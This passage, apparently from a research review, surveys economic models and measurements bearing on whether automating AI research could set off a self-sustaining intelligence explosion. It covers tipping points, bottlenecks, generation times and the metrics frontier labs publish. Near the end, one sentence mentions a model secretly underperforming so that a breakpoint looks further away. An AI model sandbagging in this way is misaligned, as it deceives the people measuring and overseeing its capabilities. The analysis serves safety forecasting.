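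To see how these uncertainties combine, Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of draws above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Only the capability condition held in another 37% of the draws, and only the efficiency condition in 7%. The 49% is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, and different ranges would give a different share. Tadepalli warns that it is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. The model could overstate the chance of an explosion because it leaves out chips for experiments, or understate it because it leaves out explosions driven by superhuman research taste.

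The comparison between the two conditions is more reliable than the 49%. The efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of draws. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth. If the model is roughly right, how quickly a company's AI becomes more efficient to run is a better indicator of whether the company is approaching an explosion than its automated share.

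### Research sectors that speed each other up

Tadepalli, like Cunningham and colleagues, mostly treats AI software as a closed system with a fixed supply of chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a whole economy, where research in one sector helps research in others. Better AI helps engineers design better chips, which run more AI. There is also a financial loop, in which AI raises output and so pays for more research and computing power. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

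Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that automating 13% of tasks in every sector is enough to tip the economy into explosive growth, and that 8% is enough to double long-run growth. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods, because returns to hardware research have diminished much less.

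The 13% depends on setting σ to one, which rules out bottlenecks, though Davidson and colleagues say they think bottlenecks are important. With σ below one, explosive growth requires AI to take over new tasks fast enough to offset the drag from tasks that only people can do. This requirement is much like Tadepalli's capability condition, applied to every sector at once.

In a simple simulation, also without bottlenecks, fully automating software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere makes output infinite within six years. Close to the tipping point, the same process can take many decades. Ord argues that infinite growth in finite time is harder to reach than models like this one suggest, because the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. But the acceleration starts at the tipping point and can matter well before output becomes infinite.

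### Whether a fixed share could mark the tipping point

| Model | Where the tipping point is | What moves it |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Where one more index point raises research effort by about 15% | The return to research, and shortages of chips or data |
| Tadepalli | Where AI labour and the cap set by human tasks both grow fast enough | How quickly AI gets cheaper to run and learns new tasks |
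| Davidson and colleagues | At 13% of tasks in every sector, without bottlenecks | Which sectors AI automates, and how fast |

The 13% is lower than the 83% in the example at the start, although σ is one in both, because the two rest on different assumptions. In the example, only better software can add AI labour, while Davidson and colleagues also let AI pay for chips and improve them. A company that buys more chips with its growing revenue may therefore be in an accelerating loop even if its software alone could not sustain one.

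Cunningham and colleagues agree with Tadepalli that the return to software research is close to one. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both rely partly on the same estimate of software progress and similar staffing data. Their conclusions sound different because Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop has been strong enough recently, while Tadepalli asks whether it would eventually become strong enough if past trends continued.

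A company can meet both of Tadepalli's conditions and not have reached the tipping point yet. The next table applies Tadepalli's central estimates to companies with different amounts of AI labour. Each number is how many times research output would double for one doubling of cumulative research effort, at the current rate of improvement. Progress is speeding up if the number is above one.

| AI labour per human researcher | 50% automated | 90% automated | 99% automated |
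|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.06 |

A company that has automated half of its tasks could be far below the tipping point or far above it, depending on how much AI labour it has. With equal amounts of AI and human labour, the company is short of labour for all its tasks, and automating more of them doesn't help. With 100 times as much AI labour as human labour, the tasks that still need humans limit progress, so automating another one helps a lot. That benefit shrinks as the remaining bottlenecks disappear, so the numbers in the last two rows fall as the automated share rises. Once AI can do nearly every task, the company needs about 14 times as much AI labour as human labour for progress to speed up.

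These numbers assume that AI keeps learning new tasks at the estimated rate. If the automated share stopped rising at 90%, the company with 100 times as much AI labour would slow down again.

A line at a fixed automated share therefore can't track the tipping point. It would come closest in a company where σ is one, the supply of chips is fixed and r is known, but even then the line would be at 83% if r were 1.2 and at 53% if r were 1.9. A developer could still choose a low share as a precaution, but that would be a conventional line with a safety margin. To track the tipping point itself, the developer would have to keep measuring how much more research each improvement in its AI makes possible, because that amount changes as AI labour grows and new bottlenecks appear.

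## Whether crossing the point changes anything suddenly

If ℰ, the elasticity that determines whether AI progress sustains its own acceleration, rose from 0.999 to 1.001 in one day, a developer would get about as much research done the day after as the day before. The growth rate of software falls very slowly when ℰ is just below one and rises very slowly when ℰ is just above one.

In Tadepalli's model, the growth rate of software changes slowly near the point. In the long run, each extra 1% of cumulative research changes that rate by (r − 1)%, where r is the lower of the efficiency returns and the capability returns. At Tadepalli's central estimate of r = 1.07, doubling all the research done so far raises the growth rate by about 5%. If r were 0.93, the same doubling would lower it by about 5%.

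In this formula, an improvement helps with research as soon as someone finds it, but a real laboratory first has to build the improvement into a model, then train and test that model.

### Whether a small lead grows or fades

Burtsev's model includes that delay. Suppose a laboratory makes a lucky discovery, and its AI is now 1% better than it would otherwise have been. Better AI makes later research more productive, which widens the lead. But the laboratory also reaches the harder problems sooner, which narrows it. Burtsev compares the two effects in a reproduction number, named after the one that epidemiologists use:

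reproduction number = (gain in research productivity from better AI × share of the gain that survives development) / (rate at which research gets harder).

Some of the gain is lost because AI-generated ideas fail their tests, wait for review or never make it into the next model. The share that survives doesn't measure autonomy, since it can be high in a laboratory where people check everything quickly and low in one where AI agents work alone but produce unusable results.

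The reproduction number is above one exactly when ℰ is above one. If AI does all the research and none of the gain is lost, the reproduction number equals λ/β, the returns to research r.

Call the reproduction number R, the yearly rate of hardening h, and the delay in years τ. Near the boundary, the lead grows each year at a rate of about

h(R − 1)/(1 + hRτ).

This rate is negative when R is below one, zero when R is one, and positive when R is above one. It changes sign without a jump.

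The table assumes a delay of half a year and hardening of 1 per year. At that rate, a lead would shrink by about 63% in a year if there were no feedback. The rate is a reasonable one to try because it is close to 1.1, the rate that results if the software level triples every year and β is about one, the average that Chan and colleagues use.

| Reproduction number | Change in the lead after a year |
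|---|---|
| 0.8 | −13% |
| 0.95 | −3% |
| 1 | 0 |
| 1.05 | +3% |
| 1.2 | +13% |
| 2 | +70% |

At 1.05, the laboratory's 1% lead grows to 1.03% after a year and takes about 21 years to double. At 0.95, the lead shrinks to 0.97% after a year. Software as a whole could be tripling every year in both cases.

If the reproduction number rose steadily from 0.5 to 2 over three years, it would pass one at the end of the first year without a sudden change in growth. A week before the crossing, a lead would be shrinking by about 0.6% a year, and a week after, it would be growing by about 0.6% a year. Two years later it would be growing by 70% a year, so the change over the whole period would be large but gradual.

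In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more people or buying more chips doesn't move the boundary, because faster research strengthens both effects equally. The extra people or chips do make a lead grow or fade faster, up to a limit that depends on the delay. With a reproduction number of 2 and a delay of six months, a lead can at most double every six months, however much research the laboratory does.

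### Fast progress on both sides of the boundary

Burtsev also simulates whole trajectories, in which the surviving share of the gain rises as AI improves while the room for further improvement shrinks. The reproduction number therefore rises at first and later falls towards zero. Burtsev places human-level general AI halfway to the limit of what current methods can achieve, and superintelligence 80% of the way there.

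| Strength of the feedback | Peak reproduction number | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| Weak, never crosses | 0.18 | 21 | 53 |
| Crosses briefly | 1.06 | 13 | 12 |
| Strong | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Very strong | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The 24 years come from expert surveys and only set the scale. Nobody has measured the strengths of feedback, so Burtsev chose values to illustrate different cases, and the dates aren't forecasts.

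In the third case, the reproduction number is above one only for a while, and it falls back below one well before AI reaches human level. AI still gets there 11 years sooner than it would without feedback, but very little of that speedup comes from crossing one. If the feedback were slightly weaker, so that the reproduction number peaked at 0.99, human-level AI would arrive only about half a year later.

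A breakthrough could cause a sudden crossing. If researchers discover a new kind of architecture, many easy improvements may become available at once, and the reproduction number could jump from 0.8 to 2. Progress would then change abruptly, but a jump from 1.2 to 3 would be just as abrupt without crossing the threshold of 1.

### Laboratories that cross together

AI companies learn from each other's papers and products, use the same software tools, and hire each other's staff, so an improvement at one can speed up research at another. Burtsev shows that a group of laboratories can be above the boundary even when every member is below it.

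Take three identical laboratories. In each round of development, a 1% lead at one of them produces a new lead of 0.7% there and 0.2% at each of the other two. A laboratory on its own has a reproduction number of 0.7, so its leads fade. But if all three start with a lead of 1%, each gets 0.7% from its own work and 0.4% from the others, which makes 1.1%. The group's reproduction number is 1.1, and leads grow from round to round. (When the laboratories differ, Burtsev puts the numbers in a matrix and takes its largest eigenvalue.)

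Burtsev compares three such networks, again with illustrative numbers. A network of three secretive laboratories, one of them exactly at the boundary, takes 6.1 years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. A network of three open laboratories, each below the boundary, takes 2.8 years with 20% less research effort. In a global race between blocs that share less but work harder, human-level AI arrives first, after 9 years, and superintelligence follows 4.4 years later.

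Every company in an industry could therefore truthfully report that its own research doesn't sustain an acceleration, even though the industry's combined research does. But in this model, a group is always above the boundary if any of its members is.

### Growth that never reaches infinity

In some models, the software level reaches infinity by a definite date above the boundary, which makes the crossing seem more dramatic than it is. Ord argues that this result depends heavily on treating research as a continuous process.

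(Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, which is ℰ when AI does all the research, and not for the ratio λ/β.)

In the standard equation, the software level A grows at a rate proportional to A^ℰ, and it reaches infinity in a finite time if ℰ is above one. Ord points out that software can grow faster than every exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. If the rate is proportional to A log A, for instance, the software level is finite at every date. A model reaches infinity in a finite time only if the time taken by each small gain, added up all the way to infinity, has a finite total. Among continuous models, only a narrow band accelerate forever without meeting this condition.

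They become the normal case when improvement comes in steps. A company builds one AI system, uses it to help build the next, and so on. Ord calls the length of each step the "generation time". Burtsev's delay plays much the same role.

For example, if software starts at level 1 and each generation adds the square of the current level, the levels are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. If a generation takes six months, software improves 3.3 million-fold in two and a half years. This growth is extremely fast, but the level is still finite after any number of years. The continuous version of the same rule reaches infinity after six months.

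A stepwise process can reach infinity by a definite date only if infinitely many generations fit in before that date. Generation times that keep halving, such as 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months, add up to no more than a year. If they fall as 6, 3, 2 and 1.5 months (six divided by the number of the generation), the total has no limit, and the process never reaches infinity. The size of each improvement matters much less, because with halving generation times, even adding the same fixed amount each generation is enough to reach infinity.

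Doubling times can shrink even when the time between generations stays the same. In the example with squares, every generation takes six months, but software doubles in less and less time.

Ord thinks that generation times probably have a floor. An AI agent can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but that improves only a small part of the system and soon runs out of gains. Better initial training takes months, and new chipmaking machines can take decades. Ord therefore expects an intelligence explosion to go through phases:

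1. Progress is exponential at the speed of human researchers.
2. AI shortens the generation time, and growth speeds up.
3. The generation time reaches its floor, and progress is exponential again, but much faster.
4. The remaining improvements run out, and progress levels off.

Self-sustaining acceleration covers only the second phase. Its start doesn't suddenly create danger, and safety doesn't return when it ends. If each generation doubles the software level, and AI cuts the generation time from a year to a month, growth rises from 2-fold to about 4,100-fold a year and then stays there, so progress remains at its fastest after the acceleration ends.

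### Whether experiments cap the acceleration

An AI workforce that doubles every few months still needs chips to test its ideas. How much this limits research depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below one, a fixed supply of chips puts a ceiling on research effort, and better software can't raise that ceiling by adding researchers. For example, if a company starts with labour and chips in balance, the two are weighted equally, and σ is 0.5, unlimited labour only doubles its research effort.

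Progress could keep accelerating under such a ceiling only if each improvement made the next one easier to find. In that case, a fixed human staff with a fixed supply of chips would already be making accelerating progress, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. If σ is above one, there is no ceiling, and whether progress keeps accelerating depends on the usual comparison of λ with β.

The two estimates of σ, 2.58 and about zero, come from how companies responded to prices. Between 2014 and 2024, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Companies used far more of it per employee and spent a larger share of their research budgets on it. Because its share rose as its relative price fell, computing power was probably replacing labour, so the two look like substitutes.

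The conclusion reverses if researchers need experiments as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs grew so much that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing power. This suggests that they couldn't do without large experiments, so labour and large experiments look like complements.

The data, 27 yearly observations from four companies, can't show which account is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed, and they acknowledge that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. The estimate of 2.58 is also fragile, since it fell to 0.89, below one, when they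 calculated the price of computing power differently.

Small experiments might make up for a shortage of chips, and Chan and colleagues note that people can already extrapolate some results from very small training runs to large ones. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, a one-off improvement in extrapolation raises the limit that chips impose but doesn't remove it. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size becomes as informative as a full-size one, a company can run a thousand times as many, but no more than that. For progress to keep accelerating, AI would have to keep finding ways to learn from smaller and smaller experiments.

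Limited computing power could therefore end an acceleration, perhaps early, but it wouldn't make the start more sudden. In the example above, the ceiling is only twice the starting level, so it would slow growth from the beginning.

### How many researchers can work at once

The standard equation also has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. With λ at 0.6, a workforce a million times as large would make progress about 4,000 times as fast, even if the researchers had no time to read each other's results.

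Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers a sudden change implausible. A factory that makes robots can't double its productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many engineers join the team, because someone has to find the improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. With a good simulator of the production line, the engineers could test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology. Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project, are an example from AI research.

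In Trammell's model, research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for dividing and combining their work. If this technology improves at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual forecasts hold. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than AI software in general, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves only at an ordinary exponential rate, automation can make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

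Two features of AI research make it hard to speed up by adding workers. Many computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs but don't necessarily shorten any of them. And a million AI researchers would have to avoid duplicating work, learn from each other's results and combine them.

Coordination should be easier for AI systems than for people. New copies can start with everything the others know, share code and experiment records without years of training, and won't leave to found a rival company. Copies of today's systems tend to think alike, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But developers may eventually be able to make a team of AI systems more varied than any human team. AI could also get better at choosing experiments, which would speed up research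 without adding workers.

Trammell expects the switch from human to AI researchers to bring a large one-time jump in how many can work together productively. This is one of the few reasons to expect a sudden change, but the jump would come from replacing people and could happen before or after feedback becomes strong enough to sustain an acceleration. The limit on how many can work together matters most once the AI workforce is enormous, so it is more likely to slow a late stage of the acceleration than to affect its start.

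Nobody has measured this limit for AI research. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, and finding the point where extra agents mostly repeat work.

### Waiting for training runs

The largest training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If every improvement required training a new model from scratch, the generation time could never be shorter than a training run.

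Training runs can get shorter, however. When the software level doubles, a company can train a model as good as the last one in half the time. If it instead splits each doubling equally between training a better model and finishing sooner, a 100-day run is followed by runs of 71, 50 and 35 days. If runs kept shrinking at that rate, infinitely many would fit into less than a year, so the need to retrain doesn't by itself prevent even the most extreme kind of explosion. Ord's floor on generation times would eventually stop the process, though.

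Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would slow an explosion. In its spreadsheet model, retraining makes an explosion take about three times as long if the first training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30 days. Unless the other assumptions are very extreme, the explosion takes more than 10 months in the first case and more than 7 in the second. Forethought describes this research as rough. A companion pen-and-paper calculation found a smaller delay because it assumed that companies would already have shortened their training runs by the time the explosion began.

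A company can also keep improving an existing model with further training or better tools instead of starting from scratch each time, and these gains arrive much sooner. Chan and colleagues list this as a possible workaround but say it is unclear how much improvement it allows.

Training time is thus the weakest of these three limits as an objection to an explosion, but the most relevant to suddenness. A company that discovers a much better training method today will usually have to wait weeks or months before it can use the resulting model in its research.

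### Sharpness, stability and danger

A laboratory just above the point where acceleration becomes self-sustaining differs very little from one just below it, with or without a delay, so the point does not meet the test of sharpness. Any sudden change will come from a breakthrough or a rapid switch to AI researchers rather than from the crossing itself.

The threshold ℰ = 1 does better on stability, but only for some changes of measure. If one researcher measures software by A and another by its square or square root, they get different values for ℰ but always agree on whether it is above one. Using the logarithm of A can change the answer. The Epoch Capabilities Index is roughly logarithmic, so its users have to ask whether the points gained per year are rising, which is equivalent to asking whether the percentage growth of A is rising.

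Ord shows that whether growth reaches infinity depends less on the measure, since a quantity and its logarithm either both become infinite or both stay finite. But some measures can become infinite while others stay finite. For example, an AI that fails one task in ten completes about ten tasks per failure. If it never fails, that number is infinite, although its success rate has risen only from 90% to 100%. Ord warns that METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this. It could become infinite when an AI does certain computer tasks perfectly, even if the AI cannot do much else.

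The boundary also depends on which system is measured, because a company, an industry, and an industry together with its chip suppliers can each have a different reproduction number. This is a more serious problem than the choice of scale, because safety frameworks apply to one company at a time.

Most of the evidence suggests that the boundary is a poor marker of danger. Chan and colleagues worry that AI could speed up threats more than defences. For example, a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture and distribute a vaccine. That risk depends on the speed of progress, which could be high on either side of the boundary. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would take a year, even without any further acceleration. An acceleration could also be confined to areas where AI can check its own answers quickly, such as mathematics and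 coding, leaving biology far behind because its experiments are slow.

The boundary marks one change that matters for safety. Below it, a company's progress will slow if it just stops adding chips and researchers. Above it, progress keeps speeding up despite such a freeze until some other limit stops it. Even this change is gradual, since with ℰ at 1.05 a freeze would still remove most of the acceleration for the first few years.

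## Whether a breakpoint can be detected before it is passed

A company could test directly whether its progress sustains its own acceleration by freezing its staff and chip supply for a year or two and seeing whether progress slowed or sped up. No company is likely to try this while its rivals keep growing, so people have to infer the answer from other measurements.

Detecting a breakpoint can mean forecasting it, recognising it as it happens, or confirming it afterwards. Economists, for example, are bad at forecasting recessions and often disagree about whether one has begun, but they can date them well in hindsight. The committee that dates US recessions announced in December 2008 that one had started in December 2007.

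Chan and colleagues say that forecasting an intelligence explosion requires knowing the returns to research and how much shortages of chips, data and human labour hold research back. To recognise one, they say, people need to know how much of the research AI does and how fast AI is improving. They leave a precise definition of an intelligence explosion to future work, which makes it harder to agree on when one has started.

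Forecasts vary a lot. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 METR study on the chance that effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert put it at 20%, and forecasters with strong track records put it at 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts concern different events, but someone planning safeguards would plan very differently depending on which one they used.

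Confirming a breakpoint after it has passed is more reliable but slow. Epoch AI dated a speed-up in its capabilities index to April 2024 using data that ran to at least November 2025, 19 months later. It confirmed only that progress was faster, not that the acceleration was self-sustaining.

### How precise the measurements would have to be

Suppose that AI does all the research, the supply of chips is fixed, β is 1, and the software level doubles every 4.5 months. If r is 1.1, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07. There are about 2.7 doublings in a year, so the growth rate rises by about 20%. If r is 0.9, it falls by about 17%. (If the doubling time is allowed to change during the year, the figures are 23% and 16%.)

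Progress eventually explodes in one case and fades in the other, but after a year the only difference is that software doubles every 3.7 months in the first case and every 5.3 months in the second.

Current estimates of efficiency progress are far too rough to detect a breakpoint before it is passed. The highest of Tadepalli's four estimates, which is based on the price of running models, is 13 times the lowest. Efficiency doubles in seven months at the highest rate and in almost eight years at the lowest.

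A constant error would do little harm, because a measure that always showed half the true rate would still show a 20% rise in it. But each estimate is also uncertain. The price-based estimate is a 3.2-fold gain a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold. A 20% higher growth rate would turn 3.2-fold into 4.1-fold, well inside that interval. The estimate also relies on a small number of models over about a year and a half, so it would be hard to repeat often enough to reveal a trend.

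Real companies also keep adding chips and staff, which can speed up progress without any feedback from AI. An observer has to subtract that contribution, which introduces more error. Tadepalli's 95% interval for the efficiency returns, 0.45 to 2.52, is consistent with both a rapid slowdown and a rapid explosion.

### Counting the work that AI does

Anthropic published the most detailed count of how much research AI does in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released by Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright in September 2026. Tadepalli explains that they divided Anthropic's model research and development into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had taken it over. In March 2026, according to Chan and colleagues, AI did 1% of this work with people supervising only in broad terms, and by August the figure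 was 26%.

This is a dramatic change, but the two published figures are a poor basis for a forecast because different curves fit them exactly. If the share keeps rising by five percentage points a month, it reaches 100% in November 2027. If it follows an S-curve, with the ratio of automated to other work continuing to double every month, it reaches 90% in January 2027 and 99% in April. Neither curve allows for the remaining tasks being harder.

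The share of tasks that AI does under light supervision can also rise suddenly when AI improves gradually. Suppose staff stop directing a task closely once AI gets it right 90% of the time. If AI improves from 85% to 95% on every task, this share jumps from zero to 100%, though AI still makes a third as many mistakes as before.

The weights cause another problem. Suppose a task takes up 10 of a team's 100 working hours, and AI then does it with one hour of human supervision. If Anthropic updates the weights, the task's weight falls from 10% to about 1%, and its automation almost disappears from the total. If Anthropic keeps the old weights, the total ignores any new work that people have taken on. In a comment on Redwood Research's blog, a reader makes a similar point, calling the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure because having AI changes what work a company does.

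Anthropic published only the totals. If it had also published the rating for each task, outsiders could check how quickly the human-only share is shrinking. Tadepalli had to infer that rate from the length of tasks that AI can do.

OpenAI published its own report, *Research acceleration*, in the same month. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the company has met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. The system can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company found that every category of research activity had increased since the start of the year.

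A company can run twice as many experiments and learn less from each, so more activity may not mean more progress. The definition of the intern also leaves out choosing the problem and defining the task, which people may be slowest to hand over. AI also still fails at some well-defined work. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

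OpenAI's milestone and Anthropic's 26% measure different things, so they can't be compared. Tadepalli points out that it isn't clear whether the statistics companies choose to report are the most useful ones for forecasting an explosion.

### Timing the tasks that AI can complete

METR's time horizon compares all models on a common scale, based on how long people take to do the tasks a model can complete. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR hired programmers and timed them on its tasks. One task, writing custom code for graphics chips to speed up a program that tests trading strategies, takes people about eight hours. GPT-2 could complete tasks that take people about two seconds, and GPT-5 could complete ones that take around three hours.

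Toner and colleagues consider the measure unusually helpful for medium-term forecasts because the trend has been fairly steady. But a forecast depends heavily on the start date used to measure the trend. The horizon doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, every 131 days when measured from 2023, and about every three months since 2024. Going from three hours to a working month would take about 3.1 years at the slowest rate, 2.1 years at the middle one and 1.4 years at the fastest.

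The horizon is less useful for recognising a change quickly. The 95% interval for its doubling time is 162 to 223 days for the whole period and 107 to 161 days since 2023. These intervals almost overlap, even though the horizon grew about 50% faster in the later period. A 20% change over one year would be much harder to detect.

The tasks are also becoming too short to measure newer models. The longest of METR's measured tasks takes people 18.5 hours. At one doubling every 131 days, a horizon of three hours passes that length in less than a year. After that, a model succeeds at nearly every task, so a horizon of 20 hours produces almost the same score as one of 200. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic document that reports Mythos Preview beating human researchers at a time horizon of 40 hours.

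METR could add longer tasks, but it would have to pay people to do them, and timing ten people on a three-month task would take two and a half years of skilled labour. Long tasks in real research also tend to be messy, with vague goals, a lot of background to learn, other people involved and no clear test of success. Toner and colleagues find that existing evaluations include very few such tasks, because clean ones are easier to set and mark. A time horizon measured on clean tasks could therefore keep rising while people still did the messy ones. Ord similarly warns that the horizon could become infinite for an AI that is perfect at a narrow set of computer tasks.

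### Measuring how much faster research goes

A company can automate many tasks without speeding up its research much. Researchers can measure the effect on speed, called uplift, with a controlled trial in which each task is randomly assigned to be done with or without AI.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an influential 2025 trial which found that AI made engineers less productive. But in a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's research staff had earlier put their own gain at about four times. Some of this difference is due to better models, since the trial tested AI from early 2025, and some is probably due to overestimation. A trial of the newer models would be needed to tell how much each contributes.

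New trials need people who are willing to work without AI, and such people will be harder to find as AI becomes more useful. A trial of realistic research projects might also take months, by which time the company would have a better model.

Even a perfect trial of this kind would not show whether acceleration is self-sustaining. It compares people with AI to people without it, but the strength of the feedback loop depends on how much a better AI adds. Cunningham and colleagues therefore want trials that measure the gain from extra capability. For example, a company could give some teams its current model and other teams an older one.

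Choosing an older model for comparison makes the gain much easier to measure, but the result is an average over a longer period and could miss a recent increase. With models one index point apart, the trial would have to distinguish a 15% gain, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, from the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues estimate. With models five points apart, the threshold is roughly a doubling of research effort, and the estimate is a gain of about 50%.

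The most informative recent measurement came from METR, an outside group. According to the website Globaia, METR studied Anthropic from August to October 2026, using internal data, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, mostly by helping researchers, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause.

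If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, then AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.8. This is much less than the fourfold gain that staff reported in their own productivity, but the two can be consistent. Redwood's guess about bottlenecks implies that a fourfold productivity gain raises total research effort by a factor of about 1.8.

METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3 instead of 2. That range is too wide to show whether the pace is still rising. A better coding tool could double the pace once and leave it there, while a self-sustaining acceleration would keep raising it even with fixed staff and chips. But METR did recognise a change within about a year, sooner than Epoch AI could from public scores.

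A model that underperformed without anyone noticing would distort all of these measurements and could make a breakpoint look further away than it is.

### Data that companies could publish

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al.) proposes 14 metrics covering the extent of automation, the pace of progress and the quality of oversight. The table lists the ones most relevant to detecting a breakpoint.

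| Measure | What growing automation would look like | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | Higher scores, including on choosing research ideas | The tasks are tidier than real research, and models soon reach the top score |
| Trials of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | AI alone catches up with mixed teams | They are expensive, and results depend on the participants' skill |
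| Computing power needed for a fixed test score | It falls faster each year | Companies may have to train extra models |
| Researchers' time, recorded by software | Less time goes to tasks AI has taken over | It raises privacy concerns |
| Use of computing power | More of it goes to running AI for the company's own work | Companies need a system for classifying its uses |
| Computing power as a share of research spending | The share rises | It also rises if a company simply runs bigger experiments |

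Trials that compare AI alone with mixed teams of people and AI are the most direct way to tell that the last human task is close to being automated. If AI alone does better, then people are slowing the work down, which is how Planned Obsolescence defines supremacy. A company could run separate trials for coding, experiments and research planning to see where people still help. The results would depend on how the teams worked together, such as whether people only reviewed the AI's work or did half of it.

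Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together, because each one misses different things. For example, if computing power takes up a growing share of a company's spending while its researchers spend their time exactly as before, that suggests the company is running bigger experiments rather than automating its research.

To track self-sustaining acceleration, Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for data on how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending, and how much AI contributes directly, such as the share of technical advances it produces. They think that tracking the condition for such acceleration, and estimating when it might be met, is arguably the most important empirical exercise in the field.

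The division of spending matters because it determines how fast total research effort is growing. If a company spends its money efficiently, the growth rate of its research effort is

g_R = S_L g_L + S_E g_E + S_K g_K,

where each S is a share of research spending and each g is a growth rate. L stands for people, E for the computing power used in experiments, and K for the computing power that runs AI researchers. Nobody outside the companies knows S_K.

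For example, suppose that over six months the software level, the staff and the computing power for experiments all grow 1.7-fold, while the computing power for running AI researchers grows 100-fold. If running AI takes up an average of 1% of spending, research effort grows 1.8-fold and the return to research is 0.93. If it takes up 10%, effort grows 2.6-fold and the return is only 0.58, so the same progress would be much weaker evidence of an approaching acceleration.

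Tadepalli's simulations suggest that data on the rate of efficiency progress would help most. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, whereas knowing the exact growth rate of METR's time horizon would remove almost none, because in most runs AI learns new tasks quickly enough anyway.

Companies have reasons not to publish such data, since it can show competitors how they work, and they may prefer to release only figures that impress investors. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the more sensitive measures in confidence, perhaps publishing totals for the whole industry. Toner and colleagues warn that strict legal requirements could backfire. Companies already share some information with government agencies informally, and they might become more guarded if disclosure were compulsory and their lawyers had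 more say over it.

### Experiments on the bottlenecks

Past data can't show how research would go with abundant AI labour and a fixed supply of chips, because no company has been in that position. Ho and Whitfill, whose estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, therefore argue for experiments.

One proposal is to randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and compare how many useful improvements they find. If those with small budgets do nearly as well, a chip shortage is less likely to stop an acceleration. The result could reverse Ho and Whitfill's own conclusion. They estimate that computing power makes up about two thirds of research input at a leading company. If computing power stays fixed and AI labour can only partly make up for it, the effective returns are a third of their estimates, or about 0.4 to 0.6, well below one.

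One proposed experiment would test whether algorithms found in small training runs still work in large ones. Another would retrain models with old and new algorithms and old and new training data, to find out how much past progress came from better data. If most of it did, that would suggest a software intelligence explosion is less likely, because better algorithms alone would achieve less.

Some of these experiments need a training run as large as the biggest commercial ones, so only a few companies could do them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper versions. Companies could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling either one alone would achieve little but doubling both would achieve a lot, researchers and computing power are strong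 complements. Such a survey could begin immediately, though managers' guesses are weak evidence.

### Why new data may not settle the dispute

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe. Participants with strong views mostly fell into two camps, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced AI and the other expecting slower progress that levels off. The report concludes that new data may not settle the disagreement in advance, because each camp can explain away evidence that seems to favour the other.

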